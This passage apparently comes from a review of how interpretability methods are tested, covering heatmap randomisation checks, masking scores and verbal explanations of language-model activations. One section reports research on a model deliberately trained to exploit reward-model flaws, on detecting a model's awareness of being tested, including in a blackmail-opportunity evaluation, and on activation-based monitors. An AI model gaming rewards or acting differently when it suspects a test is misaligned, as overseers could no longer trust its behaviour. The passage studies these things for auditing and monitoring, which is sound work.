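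Even without skip connections, cascading randomisation leaves the lower layers as trained until it reaches them. If those layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, nothing above them can use it, and the patch should stay cold. Strong responses also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron with random weights that receives a group *L* of strong inputs and a group *S* of weak ones, where every strong input is at least *K* times as large as every weak one. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group matches or exceeds it is at most

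$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right)$$

For groups of equal size and *K* = 10, this is about 3 per cent. With 100 times as many weak inputs as strong ones, it rises to 25 per cent. The theorem covers a single neuron, but the researchers saw the same tendency in whole networks. After they randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, the heatmaps still highlighted facial features and the outline of a fish.

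This is a good reason not to expect zero similarity, but it doesn't make the remaining hot spots better evidence about the decision. If the outline of a fish stays highlighted with a random classifier on top, it can't show how the trained classifier recognised the fish. We also can't use the theorem to attribute the unchanged X-ray pictures to trained lower layers, because that network had no trained layers left.

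The occlusion results also have a weakness, because blurring removes a lot of information from a patch full of edges but almost none from a patch of sky. A method that only marks edges would therefore choose patches whose blurring hurts the network's performance, even if it didn't use the network at all. An edge detector would be a useful control. If it did as well as guided backpropagation, the conflict would largely disappear.

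Binder and colleagues also doubt that a random network has any practical relevance, since nobody would deploy one, but a control doesn't have to be deployable. They are right in their main recommendation, which is to use randomisation as a yes-or-no check for whether a heatmap depends on the model, and not to rank the methods that pass. Reporting how much the class scores changed would also help, because an unchanged heatmap is suspicious only if the model's behaviour changed.

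### Adding controls

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, use a more careful design. GNN-VIEW is a tool for inspecting neural networks that forecast weather and oceans. To test its explanations, the researchers replaced all the weights of a weather model at once, with five different random draws, and made four comparisons:

| Comparison | What a high correlation would suggest |
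|---|---|
| Trained model and random model | The explanation depends little on training |
| Two random models | The architecture or the input shapes the explanation |
| Trained model and the input itself | The explanation copies the input |
| Random model and the input itself | The method copies the input even without training |

Lucatelli and colleagues credit the use of such controls to Hedström and colleagues, who proposed fixes to the test in 2024. Comparing explanations from two random models gives a baseline for judging whether a correlation is high, because it measures how similar explanations are when neither model has learned anything. It can't show what a correct map for a random model would look like, so Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies.

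For a forecast during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the trained model's integrated gradients map was always less similar to the random models' maps than those maps were to each other. The same was true for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for 50 with especially large errors. Gradient times input did about as well. Integrated gradients passed this test despite its poor reputation in image tests. Lucatelli and colleagues used ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead of rank correlation because most locations lie outside the region that can influence a given forecast, and the meaningless near-zero scores at those locations would have raised the rank correlation.

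The maps had almost no correlation with the input, but the ranking of whole variables, such as temperature and humidity, was partly related to how large the variables' values were. A map can also copy the input and still have a low correlation with it if the correlation is computed on signed values. In the earlier example of four pixels with gradients of 1, −1, −1 and 1, the correlation between the pixels and the products is zero, yet the absolute values of the products reproduce the picture. Anyone who adapts this design for image heatmaps should also compare absolute values.

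Random draws within a method can also cause differences between maps. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) measured this for SEAMS, which searches for a small set of pixels that preserves a network's output when the rest are covered with a mixture of distorted and blurred copies of the photograph. Repeating the search on the same network with different random seeds gave results that correlated at 0.83 to 0.87. The correlation between results from a vision transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny was 0.27 to 0.33.

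The results therefore depend strongly on the network, and chance in the search can't explain the difference. But the two networks differ in architecture as well as weights. The vision transformer's square patches, for example, might affect the shape of the selected regions. Comparing two networks with the same architecture but different training would isolate the effect of learning.

### Testing the displayed heatmap

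Many of these tests check only the output of the attribution formula, but an auditor sees the heatmap after every later processing step. A guided refinement step can produce the same edges for a trained network and a random one, and testing only the coarse map can't detect this.

The earlier example of joint bilateral upsampling shows how it would happen. Two cells had the values 0.2 and 0.8, and the guide had an edge after the first of four pixels. Suppose that randomising the network changes the cells to 0.7 and 0.3:

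| Network and enlargement | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, no edge in the guide | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Random, no edge in the guide | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Trained, edge in the guide | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random, edge in the guide | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The coarse map reverses when the model is randomised, so it passes the test. With the edge in the guide, the displayed maps have a correlation of −1, which would also count as a complete change, but their only edge is in the same place. To detect this, we have to compare the positions of the edges as well as the heat, for example by taking the absolute difference between neighbouring pixels. The same comparison on a plain bilinear enlargement provides a control. If the edges in the two maps agree much better with the guide than without it, the extra agreement comes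 from the guide.

This argument is an inference from how guided upsampling works. The closest experimental evidence is Adebayo and colleagues' result for Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens a Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM passed their tests, but Guided Grad-CAM failed. Its fine detail came from guided backpropagation, which hardly changed when the model was randomised.

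The outcome for AnchorUp is partly predictable because its blending weights don't depend on the network under study. JAFAR is harder to test because its weights also depend on the network's features. Random features are unlike those it was trained on, so its edges might change because the upsampler no longer works properly rather than because they reflected what the network had learned. A guide swap on the trained network would help separate these two explanations.

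As with a guide swap, the comparison should use the heat layer before blending. It should also include the size of the scores before rescaling, because a random network may produce a map whose largest value is a millionth of the original map's.

Passing this test is at most a necessary condition for a heatmap to be correct. Software could use a network's weights to seed random noise and display the noise as a heatmap. The map would change completely with every randomisation and explain nothing. Grad-CAM also passes, even though it can highlight regions that a network cannot use. A correct heatmap can fail if the trained and random networks really do depend on the same part of the picture. Failure is most informative when randomisation has destroyed the network's ability to classify, the picture contains several things that the map could have highlighted, and a plain enlargement of the same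 coarse map passes.

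## Which scores expose added structure, and which reward it?

Papers that introduce a heatmap method usually support it with scores. Some scores measure how well the map matches an object a person has marked in the picture, and others come from using the map to mask the picture and rerunning the model. A map that outlines the object but doesn't depend on the classifier can do well on both kinds.

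### Finding the object

As in the brain-scan tests, the pointing game depends only on whether the map's highest-valued pixel lies inside the object. Overlap, also called intersection over union, keeps the pixels above some fraction of the map's maximum, often half, and divides the area they share with the marked object by the total area the two cover.

Neither calculation involves the model, so a segmentation tool that outlined the dog would get nearly perfect scores on both without any information about the classifier. A faithful map can also score poorly if the classifier relies on an object's surroundings, as it may have done with gliomas.

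The scores can favour maps that don't find the object. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested ten methods on 1,401 everyday photographs in which the boxes around the objects filled 44.4 per cent of the picture on average. A randomly chosen pixel would therefore win the pointing game 44 per cent of the time. A map that coloured the whole photograph evenly would average 44.4 per cent overlap, because the shared area would be the box and the total area the picture. Grad-CAM++, the best of the ten methods, averaged less, at 42.8 per cent. HiResCAM scored 34.8 per cent, although it put more of its heat inside the boxes than Grad-CAM++ did (a median of 73.0 per cent against 64.5).

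A better version of the score divides the share of heat inside the object by the share of the picture that the object fills, so an even map always scores 1. This removes the advantage of broad maps, but a segmentation mask would still get the highest possible score. On the brain scans, LayerCAM had the best pointing-game result of the eight existing methods (30.7 per cent), even though its map hardly changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's head.

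### Masking the picture

Average drop measures how much confidence the model loses when it receives only the hot part of the picture. With *Y*ᵢ for the model's confidence on photograph *i*, *O*ᵢ for its confidence on the masked version and *N* for the number of photographs,

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}$$

Average increase is the percentage of photographs for which the masked version gets a higher confidence than the original. Suppose masking lowers the confidence in "dog" from 0.8 to 0.6 for one photograph and raises it from 0.5 to 0.7 for another. The first has a drop of 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent, and the second counts as a drop of zero. The average drop is therefore 12.5 per cent, and the average increase is 50 per cent. A good map should have a low average drop and a high average increase.

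These scores come from running the model on a masked picture, so a map can't do well if its mask removes what the model uses. But a map can still score well if its mask keeps a lot that the model doesn't use. Suppose a dog fills 20 per cent of a photograph, its head fills 4 per cent, and the classifier uses only the head. If the mask keeps the half of the picture that the map rates highest, a map of the head and a map of the whole dog both keep the head. Their scores could easily be the same, although only the map of the head shows what the classifier used.

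Deletion and insertion curves are more sensitive to the order of the pixels. Deletion removes pixels from hottest to coolest and plots the class score as they disappear. A small area under the curve is good because it means the score fell early. Insertion restores the pixels in the same order, and a large area is good.

In the same example, suppose the class score falls from 1 to 0 in proportion to how much of the head has been removed. A map that ranks the head first gives a deletion area of 0.02. A map that ranks the dog's pixels first, but in random order, gives 0.10, and a completely random order gives 0.50. Deletion separates the faithful map from the dog map, but the dog map still gets more than four-fifths of the possible improvement over chance and could easily beat a faithful map with some noise in it.

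### FeatUp's heatmap scores

*FeatUp* presents average drop and average increase as evidence that its enlarged features give better explanations. The test used class activation maps from a vision transformer, enlarged from 14 by 14 cells to 224 by 224 pixels, on 2,000 photographs the model had classified correctly. The mask kept the half of each photograph with the highest map values and blurred the rest.

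| Enlargement | Average drop | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 10.24 | 4.91 |
| Larger input photograph | 13.66 | 3.95 |
| FeatUp, fast variant | 9.83 | 5.24 |
| FeatUp, per-image variant | 8.84 | 5.60 |

The per-image variant did best on both scores. Average increase rose by only 0.69 percentage points, or about 14 of the 2,000 photographs. Average drop fell more substantially, by about a seventh of the bilinear value.

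This may mean the finer map shows what the model uses. A bilinear blob might include a patch of grass and miss the tip of an ear. If the classifier relied on the ear, a map that kept all of it would be more faithful, and the classifier would also lose less confidence.

But the photograph's edges could produce the same gain. A competent classifier can usually recognise a dog if the whole dog is visible, so a mask that follows the dog's outline will tend to preserve the evidence for "dog" wherever the outline came from. FeatUp's per-image variant uses the photograph's colours, so it could draw such an outline even if the classifier had used only the head.

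Scoring a bare segmentation mask would help to separate these explanations. A segmentation tool would outline the object, and the software would add the nearest background pixels until the mask covered half the picture, as FeatUp's masks do. If this mask also had an average drop of about 8.84, the object's shape alone could explain FeatUp's score. If its drop were clearly higher, FeatUp's map would have to contain something useful beyond the shape.

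Another control is to apply the same refinement to a random coarse map, made for example by replacing the class weights with random numbers. If refinement improved the random map's score as much as the real one's, the improvement would not depend on what the coarse map showed. If it improved the random map's score less, the result would be harder to interpret, because a random map may highlight the background, and sharper edges would then remove the dog more completely. FeatUp's results table includes neither control.

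Running the network on a larger photograph adds detail that comes from the network, without a guide, yet this method had the worst average drop in the table. That is possibly because the features themselves get worse, since *FeatUp* notes that larger inputs often degrade a model's performance. Still, a better score doesn't show that a map's detail came from the model.

When the researchers removed the small trained network that compares colours in the guide, the fast variant's average drop rose from 9.83 to 10.04, and it kept about half of its advantage over bilinear enlargement. Some of the gain could plausibly come from the photograph's own edges, but this result doesn't replace the missing controls.

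### Keeping more of the picture

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left average drop and average increase out of their evaluation because Zhang and colleagues, who developed Opti-CAM, had identified a flaw in both in 2024. One weakness follows from the definitions. If a map is hot everywhere, the mask keeps the whole photograph and the drop is zero. If the map leaves out a single corner pixel, the model's confidence will change very slightly, and it might rise in about half of the photographs. The average increase would then be near 50 per cent for a map that explains nothing.

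FeatUp's test prevents this by always keeping half the picture. Couairon and colleagues used a different rule when they evaluated JAFAR. They kept every pixel with a positive heat value and set the rest to zero, so different maps kept different amounts of the picture:

| Enlargement | Pixels with heat | Average drop | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPA | 69.6% | 8.5 | 32.7 |
| Bilinear | 59.9% | 19.0 | 18.5 |
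| FeatUp, fast variant | 58.2% | 15.3 | 24.0 |
| JAFAR | 44.1% | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| LiFT | 9.4% | 66.9 | 8.7 |

SAPA, an upsampler trained for labelling tasks, has the best scores and keeps the most pixels. LiFT, another learned upsampler, keeps the fewest and has the worst average drop. Mask size probably explains much of this, but it can't explain why JAFAR scores better than bilinear enlargement while keeping fewer pixels.

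Average gain, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, measures how much the confidence rises as a fraction of the largest possible rise. An increase from 0.5 to 0.7 counts as 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent. The tiny increases from removing a corner pixel count for almost nothing. JAFAR scored 6.5, and bilinear enlargement scored 3.4.

Couairon and colleagues also report a combined score, ADCC, that penalises large maps. It is the harmonic mean of three measures: the share of the picture without heat, the share of confidence that remains, and coherency, or how similar the map stays when the method runs again on the masked picture. JAFAR scored highest of the ten upsampling methods, at 73.3, compared with 61.7 for bilinear enlargement.

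Penalising size solves one problem, but a compact object mask still has an advantage. Suppose a segmentation tool outlines a dog that fills a quarter of the picture, and outlines it again in the masked version, so that coherency is 100 per cent. Even if masking cost 30 per cent of the confidence, the score would be

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1.00}+\frac{1}{0.75}+\frac{1}{0.70}} \approx 0.80$$

or 80 on the scale that Couairon and colleagues use. The segmentation mask would beat JAFAR without using the classifier at all.

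Opti-CAM shows that a good masking score does not ensure that a map highlights only what the model used. For each photograph, it searches for the combination of feature maps that gives the masked picture the highest class score. Yet in the blind-region test, it put more heat than Grad-CAM on the part of the picture that the network could not use.

### Pictures the model has never met

Masking, like occlusion, produces pictures unlike the training data, which is why Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues treat deletion and insertion as imperfect measures. The shape of the mask can also add evidence. If software cuts out a dog along its outline and makes everything else black, the sharp silhouette may help the classifier recognise a dog. A soft blob doesn't provide this help, so a guided map could score better even when both masks preserve the same evidence inside the dog. In deletion, the guided map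 could score worse, because removing the dog's pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole that the classifier may still recognise.

Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to retrain the model on the altered pictures, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that retraining can hide a feature's importance. Suppose a model uses one feature, and a second would work equally well. After researchers remove the first, the retrained model can switch to the second and reach the same accuracy. The first feature would then score as unimportant, although the original model relied on it completely.

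### Planting the evidence

Zhou and colleagues instead propose controlling what the model has to use. They collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse and assigned new labels by coin toss, so the birds no longer gave information about the label. They then altered part of each positively labeled photograph, for example by adding a watermark. Any model that predicts the new labels well has to rely on the alteration.

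A model trained with a planted clue may still use the original clues if they also predict the label. In an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, Adebayo and colleagues had paired each animal with a type of background and expected the model to rely on the background alone. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on this dataset could be accurate using only the animal, only the background, or both. A heatmap that highlighted the animal could therefore have been correct. Randomising the labels removes this ambiguity because the animal then no longer predicts the label.

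The researchers trained 100 networks using five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness and hue. Seventy reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on test pictures. For these networks, nearly all the heat should have been in the region where alterations could appear. They measured this share for gradient maps, Grad-CAM, LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other features.

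None of the five methods consistently put nearly all its heat in the right region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 per cent of its heat there when the region covered 40 per cent of the picture. An even map would have scored 40 per cent, so SHAP achieved about half of the possible improvement. Its results also depended strongly on the kind of alteration.

This test can catch a map that traces the object when the usual scores would reward it. If the evidence is a watermark in the corner, a map that neatly outlines the bird passes the pointing game but scores zero on this test. Average drop could detect the mistake in pictures with a watermark, because the mask would remove the watermark. But in pictures without one, the evidence is the absence of a watermark, which almost any mask preserves, so a wrong map could still show no drop.

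The attribution methods were also often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is partly because methods such as LIME can easily hide a watermark but not easily create one.

They also followed the networks during training. As accuracy rose, the networks had to rely more on the alteration, so its share of the heat in the heatmaps should have grown. SHAP showed this clearly for watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other methods and alterations. This result is harder to dismiss by disputing what counts as a perfect heatmap, because the test only requires that the share grow.

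### Edge filters as competitors

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses simpler pictures so that the relevant pixels are known exactly. Each 64-by-64-pixel picture contains one or two Tetris-like shapes, made of four squares each, on a background of noise or a photograph. In the most realistic version, the network has to tell a T from an L whatever the shape's position or rotation.

The benchmark compares 16 attribution methods with four maps that don't use the network: two edge filters, random noise and the picture itself. The Laplace edge filter beat nearly all the attribution methods on two tasks with a background of smooth noise, one where the shapes could move and turn and another with two fixed shapes.

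Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moving shapes, because the shapes had to stand out strongly for the networks to learn the task. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, retested the benchmark and attributed the filters' success to the shapes' sharp lines. In the examples they show of brain scans with artificial lesions, the edge filters failed because the lesions lacked clear edges.

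The filters' success means that a high score on such pictures is weak evidence for an attribution method, since following the sharpest edges is enough to get one, though it doesn't mean that edge detection is a good way to explain a classifier. Including an edge filter in the comparison exposes this weakness in the score.

Suppressor variables also complicate the benchmark's definition of a correct map. A suppressor variable carries no information about the class by itself, but a classifier can use it to remove noise from another input. Suppose one pixel contains a signal of 3 plus noise of 2, and a background pixel contains only the same noise. The classifier can recover the signal by subtracting the background pixel from the first, 5 − 2 = 3.

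Clark and colleagues count highlighting suppressors as an error, because they want a map to show which features are related to the outcome. That is a reasonable aim for a doctor looking for signs of a disease. But a map that is faithful to the classifier should highlight a suppressor pixel in the background, because changing it would change the classifier's score. Smooth noise creates such pixels around the shapes, and most methods did worse with it than with noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel. An edge filter may therefore have outscored the attribution methods partly because they correctly highlighted pixels that the benchmark counts as errors.

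Gjølbye and colleagues designed a method, PatternLocal, to remove suppressors from the map. It did much better than the other attribution methods on the moving shapes with smooth noise, but at best about as well as the edge filters. They also tuned every method's settings on pictures for which they knew the correct answer, which someone explaining an ordinary classifier can't do.

The test by Zhou and colleagues is closer to measuring faithfulness, because only the altered region contains information that can produce high accuracy. But a watermark or a blurred patch is much simpler than the evidence for a bird species, which may be spread over the beak, the wings and the background. The variation between kinds of alteration suggests that good results with one kind of evidence may not carry over to another.

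Planted evidence could also test guided upsampling, which Zhou and colleagues did not examine. The evidence would need to have no sharp border, because guided upsampling could copy that border and appear accurate. A faint change in hue that fades gradually, partly over a bird and partly over the sky, would work. If a network relied on the change and the refined map ended sharply at the bird's outline, that edge would be added structure.

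## Do explanations of language models add structure too?

Some tools explain language models in words, and these explanations can also include content that didn't come from the model. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes a list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the model's activations. Activation verbalisation feeds the activations of one language model, the target, into a second one, the verbaliser, which describes them in words. But the verbaliser has its own knowledge of the world, and readers can't tell from the description alone which model its content came from.

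### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two ways of doing this. Patchscopes inserts a single token's activation into the verbaliser, in place of the x in a prompt such as "The official currency of x". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of all the tokens at one layer, and trains the verbaliser to answer questions about them.

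Earlier studies had tested both methods on simple facts. The target might read a text that mentions the United States, for example, and the verbaliser would have to name the currency. Li and colleagues added a control that leaves out the activations. They gave a language model only the original text and the question. The table shows the average accuracy over six kinds of fact for two open models, each of which served as both target and verbaliser:

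| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Since the control did at least as well, LIT's accuracy is no evidence that its answers drew on anything the target had computed, though it doesn't prove that they didn't. With Llama, LIT was more accurate than the control at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 to 0.76) but less accurate at naming the country a food comes from (0.45 to 0.58). Part of LIT's advantage may come from its training in giving short answers, because only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted.

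Li and colleagues also tested how LIT could succeed without using the target's knowledge. They trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations, then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model, which also averaged 0.64. The activations therefore contain enough of the input for a verbaliser to identify the subject of the question and then answer it from its own knowledge.

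### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. They made one version of the data with attributes that fit what each name suggests, a second with the attributes shuffled, and a third with made-up names and attributes, such as a country called Lumina. In the test, the target read only "My name is" and a name.

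With Llama, LIT's accuracy at naming the right country was 0.72 in the matched version, 0.03 in the shuffled version and 0 in the made-up version. Yet the target model completed sentences about where a made-up person came from with an accuracy of 0.86.

In the shuffled version, the verbaliser's accuracy rose from 0.03 to 0.94 when the researchers scored its answers against the original countries, which the target had not learned. The verbaliser was apparently guessing a country from the name, and its guess looked like a description of the target.

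The zeros are harder to interpret. The target had stored the facts in its weights, but it may not have retrieved them when given only a name. In a later version with at most ten possible values per attribute, a simple classifier trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, compared with 0.10 for guessing among ten equally common values. The activations may therefore have contained little for a verbaliser to find, but in that case it should not have named a country.

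In the reverse experiment, the verbaliser had been trained on facts about the made-up people and the target had not. A faithful verbaliser would have scored 0, but LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. When the target had been trained on the facts and the people's names were new to the verbaliser, the averages were 0.24 and 0.35. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, especially for Patchscopes, which gets one attempt for each layer of the verbaliser. But the scores hardly depended on whether the target had been trained on the facts, and a target without that training can't have supplied the made-up values.

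The question can add content too. In one example, the target's text was about a New Zealand coin. The question included the claim that the official currency must be the shekel, and LIT's answer was that it was "indeed the Shekel".

### How far the comparison with a guide goes

A verbaliser can add facts from its own knowledge to an explanation, much as a guide can add edges to a heatmap. The text-only control is like giving a segmentation tool the photograph without the coarse map. If the tool outlines the dog as well as it does with the map, the outline is not evidence about the classifier.

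But a guide reaches the upsampler without passing through the classifier, whereas in these methods the input text reaches the verbaliser only through the target's activations. If LIT correctly recovers the text, the target still carries that text at that layer. An edge copied from a guide doesn't show that the classifier carries that edge. The verbaliser's own knowledge is more like the rule inside a learned upsampler such as LoftUp, which has learned where objects usually end. Removing what a language model knows is much harder than swapping a guide, which is why Li and colleagues had to invent people the verbaliser knew nothing about.

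A verbaliser also has more freedom. An upsampler that averages cells can only move existing values around, while a verbaliser can write anything.

### Text that has to rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a stricter method from the AI company Anthropic. A verbaliser writes a short text about one activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both start as copies of the target. With *h* for the activation, *ĥ* for the rebuilt version and *h̄* for the average activation, the score is

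$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This is a consistency check, like shrinking a refined heatmap back to its coarse map, and it has a similar gap. If the reconstructor ignores a sentence, the check won't detect that the sentence is false. The plausible tone of the texts comes from a separate source, the summaries of the input written by another Claude model. Both models learned from these summaries before the main training, and the verbaliser kept their style.

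The researchers checked the explanations' claims against the text that the target was reading. False claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same during training even though the reconstructions improved. One explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The explanations got broad themes right more often than names and quotations.

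On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so repetition is a useful filter, but it would miss false claims that the verbaliser makes consistently.

Claims about what the target was "thinking" are harder to check. In one experiment, researchers looked for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises it is being tested. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own output. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations.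 More realistic prompts led to equal or lower rates of flagged transcripts.

Li and colleagues' control would be useful here, because someone who read only the transcripts might produce the same pattern, since artificial tests are easier to recognise as tests than realistic ones. A third manipulation is better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, the explanations mentioned evaluations more often. This shows that the verbaliser responds to the activations, although the researchers had added the extra signal themselves. Subtracting the direction made the mentions rarer, which suggests that some of the signal was present before they intervened.

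The researchers could also test a claim by editing it. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended, most often to "mouse" or "house". So the rabbit claim described something that affected the poem, even though explanations in the same example also referred to a line of text that did not exist.

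Another test used a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of these flaws. AI agents with access to the explanations could work out the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data, and the explanations sometimes named the study.

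However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already held that knowledge. This matters mainly to an auditor who wants to know what drove a particular answer, rather than what the model has learned. A version trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activations also contributed.

### Audits and monitoring

Anthropic used these explanations when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. They advise reading the explanations for their themes and being sceptical of individual factual claims.

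Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only their output will miss more. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

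If such a monitor relied on explanations in words, invented details would probably be a smaller problem than omissions. Someone could check the conversation and dismiss a false alarm, but nothing prompts a check when an explanation leaves something out. In one evaluation where the model had an opportunity for blackmail, the explanations revealed awareness of the test less often than the model's own writing did. Sampling only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand probably explains much of this, but the explanations also missed this awareness at tokens right next to the model's remarks about being tested.

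A simpler tool has less room to add knowledge of its own. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts in an activation with a single linear map per layer, a fixed set of weighted sums. Such a map can't easily store facts about people. It can still return irrelevant words, and the J++ lens filters out some of them afterwards. If the filter doesn't reliably pick out the words the model wasn't using, it may make the readout tidier without making it more faithful.

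### Interpretable features in random networks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared their explanations with features from sparse autoencoders and found strong agreement. How much this agreement means depends on whether the features reflect what the model has learned.

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of activation patterns and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. To interpret a pattern, researchers collect passages in which it is active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. They then test the explanation on other passages. They highlight some tokens where the pattern is active and some where it isn't, and ask a language model to use the explanation to tell them apart.

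In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on versions with random weights. For the largest model, the explanation scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The trained versions of small models had a clearer advantage.

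A control helps explain why. A random network normally starts with the same list of numbers each time a given word appears, and some of that regularity remains after the random layers. When the researchers took a trained model and replaced each word's starting numbers with new random ones at every occurrence, the explanation scores fell almost to chance.

A pattern in a random network can therefore respond to the word "river" wherever it occurs, and "active on the word river" is then a correct explanation. Crediting that response to training would be a mistake, as it would be for the outline of a bird that survives randomisation in a heatmap. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the usual scores don't show. In the random networks, patterns tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained ones they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.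 This fits the idea that trained networks develop more abstract features, but a pattern can respond to many different tokens without representing an abstract concept.

Other experiments have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, which is consistent with the result for small Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its meaningful units, such as rare words, are already sparse in the input, while useful chess concepts may not be.

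### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. If we run 1,000 unrelated comparisons and accept any result with less than a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance, about 50 will pass by chance alone.

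*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration with BERT. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the model with random weights. Some of its activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) predicted this better than chance.

The paper acknowledges that the usual statistical correction would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss as chance, because a random network still gives different words different activations, and the probe can probably learn from the labels which words go with good reviews. In that case, the information about the words comes from the input and the probe learns what they mean for a review during its own training, so BERT doesn't need to have learned anything.

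The paper therefore proposes running the whole method on *B* randomised copies of the network and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, but only if none of them matches the trained network.

With 1,000 review sentences and 100 random copies of BERT, every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random copies. The later layers did show a growing advantage, and the result doesn't prove that training added nothing. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the test could distinguish only the middle layers from the random copies.

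A third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones. Comparing the trained model only with guessing would have made it look as if its layers had added geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

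Random copies help with only some kinds of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which includes chance variation between samples and uncorrected multiple comparisons, from non-identifiability, in which incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well. More data of the same kind reduces chance variation but can't show which of those explanations is right.

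The paper's example is a tiny model that copies an input of 0 or 1 to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. If we switch off B by setting it to 0, the output is still correct for every input, so the explanation that A produces the output fits perfectly. The explanation that B produces it fits equally well, because we can switch off A with the same result. Testing more inputs would not help us choose between them. Covering one of a dog's ears at a time has the same problem, because it can't reveal that a classifier uses both.

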